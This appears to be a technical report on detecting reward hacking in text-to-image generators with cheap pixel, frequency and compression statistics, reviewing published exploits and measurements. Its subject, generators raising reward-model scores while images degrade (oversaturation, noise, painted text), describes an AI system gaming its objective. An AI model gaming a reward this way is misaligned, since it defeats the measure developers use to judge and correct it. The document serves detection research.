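# Detecting off-distribution outputs of reward-optimised image generation with simple statistics

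## How images are optimised for a reward, and how they go wrong

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, which produces a base model whose pictures resemble the training data, both good and mediocre. They then often try to make it produce pictures that people like better. Asking people to judge every image would take too long, so developers use a reward model, a program that scores an image, usually together with its prompt, as a substitute for human judgement. They adjust the generator, or the way they sample images from it, to raise the scores.

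At first, higher scores usually mean better images, but with further optimisation the scores can keep rising while the images get worse. Colours may turn garish, fine noise may spread over the image, limbs may be duplicated, or the picture may stop matching the prompt. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation. An exploit is an image pattern that a reward model overvalues, such as extreme saturation.

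Developers mostly catch reward hacking by looking at samples, which is slow. A detector is a rule that gives an image or a batch of images an anomaly score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The detectors that need the least computation use a simple statistic of the pixels, of the random numbers used to generate the image, or of its reward scores. The problems they can catch depend on how the optimisation changed the images.

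### From random noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or the related flow models. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network) starts from pure noise, a long list of numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network, steered by the prompt, removes a little noise at a time until a clean image remains. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

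Some samplers use randomness only at the start, while others add fresh noise at every step. In both cases, the random numbers determine the image for a given prompt, as Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. Together, these random numbers are the input noise, $z$. For a fixed prompt, sampling is then a function $x = M_\theta(z)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $x$ is the image.

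A flow model gets from noise to image by following a velocity field. At each moment the network outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, a direction and speed for moving the current noisy latent. In the notation of Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, the finished latent is the starting noise minus all the accumulated movement:

$$x_0 = \epsilon - \int_0^1 v_\theta(x_t, t)\,dt$$

A small but consistent error in the velocity therefore adds up over the whole path. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 are flow models.

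### The reward models

Most of the common reward models are derived from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings.

- CLIP score is the similarity between the embedding of the image and that of the prompt. No human preferences went into it.
- Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt and predicts how beautiful people would find the image. According to Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, it is a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10, and the images with the highest ratings are mostly artworks.
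- HPS (Human Preference Score, with versions 2 and 2.1) and PickScore are copies of CLIP that their developers trained further on people's choices between images.
- ImageReward also predicts human preference, but its starting point was BLIP, another image-and-text network.

Some rewards check an image's content instead of its appeal. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used two such rewards. Grounding DINO is an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names, and ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match. A reward can also be a plain formula, such as the average brightness of the pixels or the image's file size after JPEG compression.

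All learned reward models are imperfect, to different degrees. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured how often four reward models agreed with human choices on two preference datasets. CLIP agreed 60.3% of the time, not far above chance, and HPS 72.9%. Two newer models, ICT (for text-image alignment) and HP (for human preference), reached 87.6% and 88.5%. The same research group built ICT, HP and one of the two datasets, so the top figures may overstate how well these models perform. Ba and colleagues hypothesise that weak reward models are easier to hack than strong ones because a generator can more easily raise their scores through superficial features.

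### Three places to optimise

The obvious place to act is the generator's weights. Black and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in a method with the name DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). They treat each denoising step as a decision. Every step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to compute exactly, whereas the probability of the finished image is not. DDPO generates a batch of images, scores only the final ones, and changes the weights along

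$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. In words: make the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. The method needs nothing from the reward but a number, which is why it works even for JPEG file size.

If the reward model is a neural network, developers can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score, then backpropagate that gradient through the sampler to the weights. Tang and colleagues write the objective of these methods as maximising $\mathbb{E}_z[r(M_\theta(z))]$ over $\theta$. Ba and colleagues also optimise this way, but pass the gradient through only the last two denoising steps to save memory. Reward gradients are fast but seem to lead to reward hacking sooner. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes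 reinforcement learning as less prone to hacking but needing many more samples.

A common way to restrain either method is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The goal becomes reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and a small $\lambda$ makes the penalty weak.

Optimisation can also change the input noise instead of the model's weights. For each image, Tang and colleagues start from random noise $z$ and improve it by repeated gradient steps, $z_{\text{new}} = z + \ell\,\nabla_z r(M_\theta(z))$, where $\ell$ is the step size. In their preferred set-up, they adjust both the starting noise and the fresh noise at each of 50 denoising steps. This gives them roughly fifty times as many numbers to tune as the starting noise alone, and the reward climbs faster. The generator is still the base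 model, but it now receives noise that ordinary sampling might never have drawn.

The mildest option is selection, which means generating $n$ images, scoring them all and keeping the best. If a certain kind of image has probability $p$ under the base model, the chance that the winner is of that kind is at most $np$, because at least one of the $n$ samples must be of that kind. Picking the best of 100 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most one in ten thousand. Selection can still favour an exploit that the base model occasionally produces, but it cannot move far from what the base model does. The bound no longer holds once developers train on the winners. Black and colleagues tested such a scheme, which keeps only samples whose reward exceeds a cut-off $C$, fine-tunes the generator on them and repeats, so each round after the first starts from a generator that has already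 shifted.

### Hacking inside and outside the base model's range

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score while lowering the quality the score is meant to measure. Ba and colleagues define it for a single image by comparing that image with all the images people would find acceptable for the same prompt. The image is hacked if at least one reward model scores it higher than every acceptable image, but people rate it worse than all of them. For example, if the highest HPS score among acceptable pictures of a lighthouse is 0.30, a picture that hacks HPS scores above 0.30 and looks worse to people than the poorest acceptable one.

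The definition is exact, but it can't be used as a detector because nobody has the complete set of acceptable lighthouses, let alone people's ratings of them. It is also strict, since it excludes a badly malformed image whose score is merely good. Simple detectors use an easier test. They check whether an image is off-distribution, meaning that the base model is very unlikely to produce it for the same prompt.

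Being hacked and being off-distribution are different properties, so Tang and colleagues separate two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the generator exploits a shortcut in the reward function, but its images remain barely distinguishable from the base model's own. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the generator produces images that the base model would not generate at all.

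Their toy example shows how optimising for a reward can push an image off-distribution. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a flat ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre. The reward was highest at (1.4, 1.4), nearly two units from the centre, and fell with the squared distance from that point. On the ring, the highest reward is about −0.61, at the outer edge near (0.85, 0.85). Points off the ring can score higher, up to 0. After 1,000 gradient steps on the input noise, every sample had left the ring.

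In their image example, they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a "black duck" and optimised the input noise for brightness, the average value of all pixels. After 50 gradient steps the duck was white. A white duck is an ordinary picture, and it is off-distribution only because the prompt asked for a black one. A detector therefore has to take the prompt into account, because one that compares the image with duck pictures in general would not flag it.

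Tang and colleagues chose brightness as the reward and prompted for black animals because the conflict between prompt and reward provokes the problem. When they optimised Aesthetic Score, HPS or PickScore instead, the images were less likely to leave the base model's range, and their statistical test on the input noise gave a weaker signal. The duck is therefore an example of what can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens with the rewards people actually use.

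A statistic such as saturation or noise level can flag an image only if its value for that image is unusual. If an exploit produces images that the base model would also produce, the distribution of every such statistic stays roughly the same, and moving the threshold will not help. Black and colleagues found something close to this when they used DDPO to optimise for Aesthetic Score, which turned a generator of naturalistic images into one of artistic drawings. Each drawing may look normal on its own, but a batch containing only drawings is unusual for a generator that used to make photographs. Simple detectors of single images are therefore best suited to off-distribution exploits. Detecting exploits within the base model's range requires comparing whole batches or judging quality independently.

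### Scoring a detector

A detector compares outputs with a reference set of images accepted as ordinary, for example a few hundred samples from the base model for the same prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anomaly score is an image's average colour saturation on a scale from 0 to 1, and that 95 of 100 reference images score below 0.50. A threshold of 0.50 should then give a false-positive rate, the share of acceptable images that are flagged, of about 5%. People have judged nine new images. The five good ones score 0.22, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.60 (the last is a field of poppies), and the four hacked ones score 0.33, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.71. At 0.50 the detector catches three of the four hacked images but also flags the poppies, so the false-positive rate here is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops it flagging the poppies but makes it miss a second hacked image.

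AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad image above a random good one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Four bad and five good images make 20 pairs. The bad image at 0.33 scores above three of the good ones, the one at 0.58 above four, and the other two above all five. The detector therefore ranks 17 of the 20 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score good images above bad ones, as a detector that looks for high saturation would if the exploit were washed-out colour.

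A detector's usefulness depends on how common hacked images are, which AUROC and the false-positive rate do not take into account. If 10 images in 1,000 are hacked, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms, or about five for each hacked image, even if it catches all 10.

### The known exploits

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Black and colleagues, contains some of the earliest examples for diffusion models. Their base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their simplest prompts were names of animals. When they rewarded small JPEG files, the backgrounds disappeared and the animals became smooth. When they rewarded large files, high-frequency noise and sharp edges appeared, because JPEG compresses these badly. According to the paper's project page, the model destroyed all meaningful image content on every objective they tried, given enough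 training.

They also found a different kind of exploit. To reward images for matching the prompt, they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each image, then measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator painted text that loosely resembled the right number instead of learning to count. Researchers call this a typographic attack because the vision-language model bases its answer on the lettering rather than the animals. The colours and noise level of such a picture can be normal, so a pixel statistic would probably miss it.

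Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, compared how four reward models can be exploited. They trained a fast generator to imitate Stable Diffusion 2.1 in two to four steps, and added a reward term with an adjustable weight $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ extremely high showed what each reward model overvalues. ImageReward led to high-frequency noise. HPSv2.1 led to more saturated colours and repeated objects from the prompt, and PickScore led to more muted colours. With CLIP score, the text of the prompt appeared in the image, which is a second case of lettering as an exploit.

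Li and colleagues' noisy ImageReward images also show why a second reward model may not help. On prompts for photographs, adding an ImageReward term raised the HPSv2.1 score of the four-step images from 19.2 to 31.8, despite the noise. Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images as a group are from real ones (lower is better), rose from 19.1 to 42.7. Li and colleagues conjecture that HPSv2.1 misses the noise because it shrinks each image before scoring it, which averages fine noise away. This is plausible, but it can only be part of the explanation. HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP score all shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, as ImageReward does, yet optimising hard for any of the first three did not produce the noise. Something else about ImageReward must encourage it.

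Ba and colleagues describe newer signatures of reward optimisation, from Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. HPS caused oversaturation, distorted sharpness and distortions like vertical stripes. CLIP caused blurry images with pixelated texture and lost detail. HP caused artifacts along edges and oversaturated colour transitions. ICT had the mildest effect, with overly smooth transitions and little depth. When they trained on all four rewards together and checked every 100 steps, the HPS signature appeared at step 200. They removed HPS and went back to an earlier checkpoint, and the CLIP signature then appeared at step 600. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions by summarising a collection of early, mild breakdowns. They are useful labels, but nobody has turned them into measurements.

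Pan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium and FLUX.2 on PickScore or HPSv2, and the resulting images had boosted contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural white balance. On Stable Diffusion with PickScore, the network's velocities grew by 5% to 15% under three different training methods. They calculated that a velocity too large by a small fraction $\delta$ raises the energy of the finished latent by about $2\delta$. In the decoded images, the variance of brightness across the picture was 24% to 46% higher than for the base model.

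| Reward | Visible signature | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small JPEG file | Missing backgrounds, smooth surfaces | Black and colleagues |
| Large JPEG file | High-frequency noise, sharp edges | Black and colleagues |
| Match with LLaVA's description | Painted text in place of the right number of animals | Black and colleagues |
| Brightness | Black animals turn white | Tang and colleagues |
| Aesthetic Score | Artistic drawings in place of naturalistic images | Black and colleagues |
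| Aesthetic Score | The same style, background and sunlight in every image | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageReward | High-frequency noise | Li and colleagues |
| HPSv2.1 | Saturated colours, repeated objects | Li and colleagues |
| HPS | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Ba and colleagues |
| HPS | Vivid backgrounds, unrealistic and oversaturated colour | Hong and colleagues |
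| PickScore | Muted colours | Li and colleagues |
| PickScore or HPSv2 | Boosted contrast, over-sharpened edges, odd white balance | Pan and colleagues |
| CLIP score | Prompt text written into the image | Li and colleagues |
| CLIP score | Pixelated texture, lost detail, blur | Ba and colleagues |
| HP | Edge artifacts, oversaturated colour transitions | Ba and colleagues |
| ICT | Overly smooth transitions, loss of depth | Ba and colleagues |
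| Grounding DINO or ORM | Simple scenes centred on the objects, little variety | Hong and colleagues |

Oversaturation under HPS is the best-supported signature, reported by Li, Ba and Hong and their colleagues across three different generators and different training methods. Other signatures are less consistent between studies. Optimising for PickScore muted colours in 2024 but boosted contrast in 2026, and optimising for CLIP score produced lettering in one study and blur in the other. The studies differ in base model and in how strongly they optimised. Li and colleagues deliberately over-optimised, while Ba and colleagues collected breakdowns at an early stage. A signature therefore seems to depend on the whole set-up, not on the reward model alone.

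As the table shows, an exploit can drain colour as well as add it, so a detector should flag both unusually low and unusually high values of a colour statistic. A detector that works on one generator also needs to be tested again on the next. Most of the entries describe example images without counting how many images showed the pattern, so the table is more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting how well the measurement will work.

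### What rises and falls during training

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps in four separate runs, each with a different reward: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, or HPS and Grounding DINO together. During training they tracked these three rewards and five other scores: Aesthetic Score, PickScore, DeQA (which measures image quality), VQAScore (which measures match with the prompt) and UnifiedReward (which measures both). Janus-Pro builds an image from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than starting from Gaussian noise, so tests on the input noise cannot be applied to it.

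Each run mostly improved what it was rewarded for. Under Grounding DINO or ORM, the training reward rose steadily while the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality clearly fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for correct composition and for match with the prompt. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200, because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The combined run was steadier and its gains were moderate, but its images were still oversaturated.

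They found one kind of failure in the images from all four runs, the structural artifact, which is a local error of form. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, limbs and outlines doubled, and in one image a human body had merged with the head of a bear. They argue that nothing in training discourages such errors because none of the rewards measures local structure. They then built a small artifact detector and added it to the training reward.

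It is less clear that training on the rewards causes these artifacts. The evidence for them is a set of example images, with no count of malformed images before and after training. The artifact detector's scores did not improve in any run, which is consistent with a generator that already made such errors and rewards that did not penalise them. All four trained models scored higher than the untrained one on WISE, a separate benchmark that rates realism among other things. Janus-Pro-1B scored 0.36 before training, 0.45 after training on HPS, 0.41 on Grounding DINO, 0.48 on ORM and 0.48 on the combination. The trained models can be more realistic on average and still produce some malformed images, such as a man with a bear's head.

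If the base model already makes doubled limbs, an image with doubled limbs is not off-distribution, however bad it looks. Its colours, noise level and file size may all be normal. Simple anomaly statistics may therefore be least able to detect doubled limbs, the failure that turned up under every reward.

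## Colour, frequency and compression statistics of the finished image

Garish colour, boosted contrast, fine noise and blur alter pixels across most of the image, so a statistic computed from all the pixels should shift when any of them is present. A doubled limb does not alter most of the image in this way. These statistics take a fraction of a second to compute and require no access to the reward model.

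### Colour and brightness

Let $R$, $G$ and $B$ be a pixel's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. In the HSV colour model (hue, saturation, value), the pixel's saturation is

$$S = \frac{\max(R,G,B)-\min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}$$

with $S=0$ for black. Any grey has saturation 0, the pale pink (1, 0.8, 0.8) has 0.2, and pure red has 1. The mean of $S$ over the image should catch the oversaturation that HPS tends to produce. The standard deviation of $S$ shows how evenly the colour is spread. One red umbrella in a grey street gives a low mean and a large spread, while an image that is garish everywhere gives a high mean and a small spread.

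Brightness and contrast come from a greyscale version of the image, with $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$ for each pixel. The mean $\bar Y$ is the brightness, and the standard deviation over the $N$ pixels is the root-mean-square (RMS) contrast:

$$C_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum (Y-\bar Y)^2}$$

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) and *ReGain* (2026) both use mean saturation and RMS contrast. They study images made with strong guidance, a sampler setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence, rather than images optimised for a reward. The same formulas should still detect the increased contrast that Pan and colleagues found after training on PickScore or HPSv2. The 24% to 46% rise they found in brightness variance corresponds to a rise of about 11% to 21% in RMS contrast.

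Another useful statistic is the share of clipped pixels, those with at least one colour channel at 0 or 1, the ends of the scale. It should catch exploits that push colour or brightness as far as the file format allows. *MIRA* (2025) repeats the brightness test of Tang and colleagues and shows an overly white, unrealistic image that this statistic would probably flag.

HSV saturation can be misleading in dark areas. The pixel (0.04, 0.01, 0.01) looks black, but its saturation is 0.75, so a night scene can score as highly saturated. A common alternative is the CIELAB colour space, which separates lightness $L^*$ from two colour axes, $a^*$ (green to red) and $b^*$ (blue to yellow). Chroma, $C^* = \sqrt{a^{*2}+b^{*2}}$, measures the strength of a colour and stays small for nearly black pixels.

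*PDMD* (2026), a paper on making video generators faster, reports mean chroma and the ratio of mean chroma to mean lightness. These two measures can rank methods differently by how much they oversaturate. On the video model Wan2.1, a speed-up method called AnyFlow raised mean chroma by 20% and the ratio by 3%, while another, DMD, raised mean chroma by 9% and the ratio by 21%. *PDMD* also warns that lower saturation alone does not prove better quality.

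### Noise and sharpness

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With $x_{i,j}$ for the greyscale value in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$TV = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big)$$

Fine noise sharply raises total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so this statistic should detect the noise that Li and colleagues found when they optimised hard for ImageReward. It is less useful against over-sharpening. If a row of pixels rises from 10 to 18, the differences add up to 8 whether the rise is gradual or a single step. The total increases only when strong sharpening leaves halos beside the edge, as in the row 10, 10, 9, 19, 18, 18, which has a total of 12.

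The Laplacian tells a jump from a gradual climb. It compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$\Delta_{i,j} = x_{i+1,j}+x_{i-1,j}+x_{i,j+1}+x_{i,j-1}-4x_{i,j}$$

$\Delta$ is zero on a steady ramp and large on either side of a sharp edge, so its variance over the image rises with noise and sharpening and falls with blur. To separate noise from sharpness, a detector can estimate noise only in smooth regions such as sky, which have few real edges, by subtracting a smoothed copy of the image and measuring what remains.

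### The power spectrum

A Fourier transform writes the greyscale image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$, its power is $|F(u,v)|^2$. Averaging the power over all directions gives the radially averaged power spectrum:

$$P(f) = \text{mean of } |F(u,v)|^2 \text{ over waves with } \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\approx f$$

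*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) notes that $P(f)$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$ in natural images, so doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the power. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, $\log P(f) = c - \alpha \log f$, with $\alpha$ about 2. Noise adds power at high frequencies and flattens the line, while blur makes it steeper. A test of the slope should therefore catch both noise and over-smoothing. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) fits the line between 0.005 and 0.4 cycles per pixel, which leaves out the lowest and highest frequencies.

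*ReGain* instead measures the share of power above a quarter of the Nyquist frequency, the highest frequency that a pixel grid can represent. This share depends strongly on the slope. In a calculation for an idealised image 512 pixels square, it is 25% with a slope of 2, about 7% with a slope of 2.5, and 53% with a slope of 1.5. Pure noise has about 94% of its power in this band, so adding noise with a tenth of the image's variance raises the share from 25% to 31%.

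The calculation has to leave out the zero-frequency term, which represents the image's average brightness. *ReGain* explains that this term would otherwise dominate the total and make the statistic depend partly on contrast. For example, if an image has mean brightness 0.5, RMS contrast 0.2 and a true high-band share of 25%, including the zero-frequency term lowers the measured share to 3.4%. Raising the contrast to 0.3 without changing any pattern then nearly doubles the measured share, to 6.6%.

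A spectral slope or a single share of power can miss anomalies at middle frequencies. *CSFlow* (2026) links a "cartoonish" look in generated images to weak power at middle and high frequencies. It measures this by comparing the spectra of generated and real images band by band, using logarithms because power varies by several orders of magnitude between bands. Radial averaging can also hide an exploit, because it dilutes extra power that is concentrated in one direction. For example, the vertical stripes that Ba and colleagues saw under HPS add power only at horizontal frequencies. A detector for stripes or grids should keep the directions separate.

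Frequency statistics can't replace colour statistics. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (2025) traces the oversaturation of strongly guided images mainly to low-frequency signals, and its images stayed oversaturated even after losing some fine detail. If oversaturation from reward optimisation behaves the same way, an image with badly distorted colour could still have a normal high-frequency statistic.

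### JPEG file size

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the weight of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine patterns, and stores the result compactly. A smooth block needs few non-zero weights, and a noisy block needs many. The statistic is the number of bits per pixel,

$$b = \frac{8 \times \text{file size in bytes}}{\text{width}\times\text{height}}$$

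at a fixed quality setting with the same JPEG software. An unusually large file should catch noise and excess detail, and an unusually small one should catch missing backgrounds and blur. However, the total can hide changes that cancel. An image with an empty background and a noisy subject might have an ordinary file size.

### Natural-scene statistics

BRISQUE and NIQE are no-reference quality metrics, programs that predict perceived quality from one image without a clean original. Both rely on a regularity in photographs that appears after normalising each pixel by its surroundings:

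$$\hat I_{i,j} = \frac{I_{i,j}-\mu_{i,j}}{\sigma_{i,j}+C}$$

Here $I$ is the greyscale value, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in a small window around the pixel, and $C$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary photographs, the normalised values form a regular bell-like histogram. Both metrics fit it with a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-(|x|/\beta)^{\gamma})$. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 gives an ordinary bell curve, and smaller values give a sharper peak with longer tails. Noise tends to push the shape towards the ordinary bell curve, and blur tends to sharpen the peak. Both metrics also use products of neighbouring values as features, because distortions change how neighbouring pixels relate.

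The two metrics use these features differently, as *VCR* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, describes. BRISQUE feeds them to a regression model, which learned from human ratings to turn features into a quality score. NIQE needs no ratings. It summarises the features of undistorted photographs by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores an image with features $f$ by its distance from them:

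$$NIQE = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance scales each difference by how much that feature normally varies. For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations 0.10 and 0.05. An image that differs from the mean by 0.30 on the first and 0.05 on the second is 3 standard deviations away on the first and 1 on the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{9+1}\approx 3.2$.

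NIQE and BRISQUE should respond to noise, blur and harsh sharpening. They should respond much less to a uniform change of contrast, because doubling the contrast doubles both $I-\mu$ and $\sigma$ and leaves their ratio almost unchanged. They also use only greyscale values, so saturation has little effect on them. A detector for HPS-style exploits would therefore need a separate colour statistic.

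Nobody seems to have published NIQE or BRISQUE values for reward-tuned text-to-image generators, so their usefulness here is inferred from their performance on other kinds of distortion. They are rough guides even on standard image-quality datasets. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports average correlations with human ratings between 0.39 and 0.58 across six test sets. Refitting NIQE's $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to images from the base model would be an easy improvement, because its distance would then measure departure from the generator's ordinary output instead of from photographs.

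### From a statistic to a test

A statistic becomes a test when a detector ranks the new image among the reference images. If $n$ reference images have values $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and the new image has value $t$, the p-value for an unusually high value is

$$p_{\text{high}} = \frac{1+\#\{i: t_i \ge t\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The added 1 counts the new image itself. If that image comes from the same source as the reference set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so flagging images with $p \le 0.01$ gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so a test at 1% needs at least 99 reference images.

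The test should also look for unusually low values, because exploits can remove colour as well as add it. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), optimising for HPSv2 led to severe oversaturation at around step 160 while the reward kept rising, but optimising for UnifiedReward made the images drift towards an unnatural dark style. Ordinary photographs show a similar pattern. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), observers saturated or desaturated images to make them uglier, and the most extreme examples include both very wide and very narrow ranges of colour.

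A two-sided test computes $p_{\text{low}}$ in the same way, by counting reference values at or below $t$, then doubles the smaller of the two p-values and caps the result at 1. Doubling accounts for the two chances to raise a false alarm. It also doubles the smallest possible p-value, so a two-sided test at 1% needs at least 199 reference images.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer uses the base model to generate 399 images of a lighthouse, then compares one new image with them on five statistics.

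| Statistic | New image | Reference images at least as high | Reference images at least as low | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean saturation | 0.61 | 1 | 398 | 0.010 |
| High-band share | 31% | 3 | 396 | 0.020 |
| Clipped pixels | 4% | 7 | 392 | 0.040 |
| JPEG file size | 212 KB | 39 | 360 | 0.200 |
| Mean brightness | 0.47 | 219 | 180 | 0.905 |

For saturation, $p_{\text{high}} = (1+1)/400 = 0.005$, and doubling this gives a p-value of 0.010. A detector that flags an image whenever any of the five p-values is at most 0.01 therefore flags this one.

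That rule flags a good image if it fails any of the five tests. If each test alone flags 1% of good images, the five together flag 1% if they always agree, 4.9% if they are independent, and at most 5%, when their false alarms never overlap. Pixel statistics often move together, since noise raises total variation, the high-band share and file size at once, so the true rate usually lies between 1% and 4.9%.

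The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.2% for each. With 399 reference images, the detector could then never flag an image, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/400, or 0.5%. It would need at least 999 reference images.

A better correction treats the smallest of the five p-values as a new statistic. The developer also computes it for each reference image, ranking that image against all the others, including the new one. Suppose 11 of the 399 reference images have a smallest p-value of 0.010 or less. The combined p-value of the new image is then $(1+11)/400 = 0.03$, so a detector would flag it at a 5% threshold but not at 1%. This correction keeps the intended false-positive rate without assuming that the tests are independent.

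Generating hundreds of reference images for every prompt takes a lot of compute, but a developer monitoring a training run can reuse a fixed list of prompts. The developer can then compare averages over many images, which also reveals shifts too small to see in one. If saturation normally varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, a rise of 0.02 is invisible in a single image, but it is almost three times the standard error of the difference in mean saturation between two independent sets of 400 images.

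### Measurements on reward-tuned images

Few papers measure pixel statistics on reward-tuned images. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. They trained the flow model FLUX.1 dev with several reinforcement-learning methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. One of them, DanceGRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

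The DGPO paper measures Laplacian variance, high-frequency energy, brightness variation around edges (a sign of halos) and noise in smooth regions. It also uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to score each image from 0 to 5 for unnatural sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns. DGPO is the paper's own training method, designed to reduce such artifacts.

| Model | Laplacian variance | High-frequency energy | Edge variation | Noise | Artifact score |
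|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev (base model) | 977 | 26 | 61 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| DDPO | 3895 | 68 | 71 | 0.78 | 1.87 |
| Online DPO | 2752 | 44 | 62 | 0.61 | 1.74 |
| MixGRPO | 3900 | 82 | 66 | 2.65 | 2.21 |
| DanceGRPO | 5348 | 91 | 68 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| DanceGRPO with early stopping | 3604 | 77 | 65 | 2.29 | 2.39 |
| DanceGRPO with DGPO | 1421 | 45 | 57 | 0.93 | 1.26 |

Under DanceGRPO, three measures of fine detail rose sharply: Laplacian variance more than fivefold, high-frequency energy 3.5-fold and noise almost eightfold. Edge variation rose by only 11%, so how clearly this exploit showed depended heavily on the statistic used.

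The DDPO run is the most interesting for detection because a developer who watched only the reward scores would have seen a slight improvement. Its HPS score rose from 0.312 to 0.313 and the other reward scores in the comparison rose by up to 3.7%, but Laplacian variance quadrupled and the artifact score almost tripled.

Tan and colleagues offer an explanation for the fine detail. In DanceGRPO, all images in a group start from the same noise and differ only in the fresh noise that the sampler adds at later steps. The images have almost the same layout, so only the details can make one score higher than another. Training then pushes the network to reproduce the noise that happened to score well. If this is right, statistics of fine detail should work best for training methods that share the starting noise.

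The statistics are less reliable for judging how bad the damage is. Across all 13 models, Laplacian variance and artifact score give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Among the eight trained models that did not use DGPO, the correlation is only about 0.4. Early stopping, for instance, cut Laplacian variance by a third while the artifact score rose from 2.04 to 2.39. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pixel measures cannot show whether a detail is natural or relevant to the prompt.

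The figures are averages for each model and don't give the spread between images, which is needed to calculate an AUROC or a false-positive rate. A fivefold increase suggests little overlap between the two sets of images, but a few extremely noisy images could also raise the average that much.

JPEG statistics are less encouraging. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on several rewards and used JPEG compressibility to measure how much visual information the images contain, with higher values meaning more information. The model trained on CLIP score collapsed, and its accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Its JPEG value fell by only 11%, from the base model's 313 to 280. FLUX.1-dev, without any of this reward training, scored 271,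 so a threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the collapsed model.

Training on the HP reward raised the same statistic by 7%, to 335. In a user study with 300 prompts, people preferred the HP-trained model to the base model 71% of the time. A detector that treated every shift from the base model as damage would have flagged this improvement. The JPEG value of a whole model is therefore of little use without a reference set from the same generator, and even then a shift is only a reason to look at the images.

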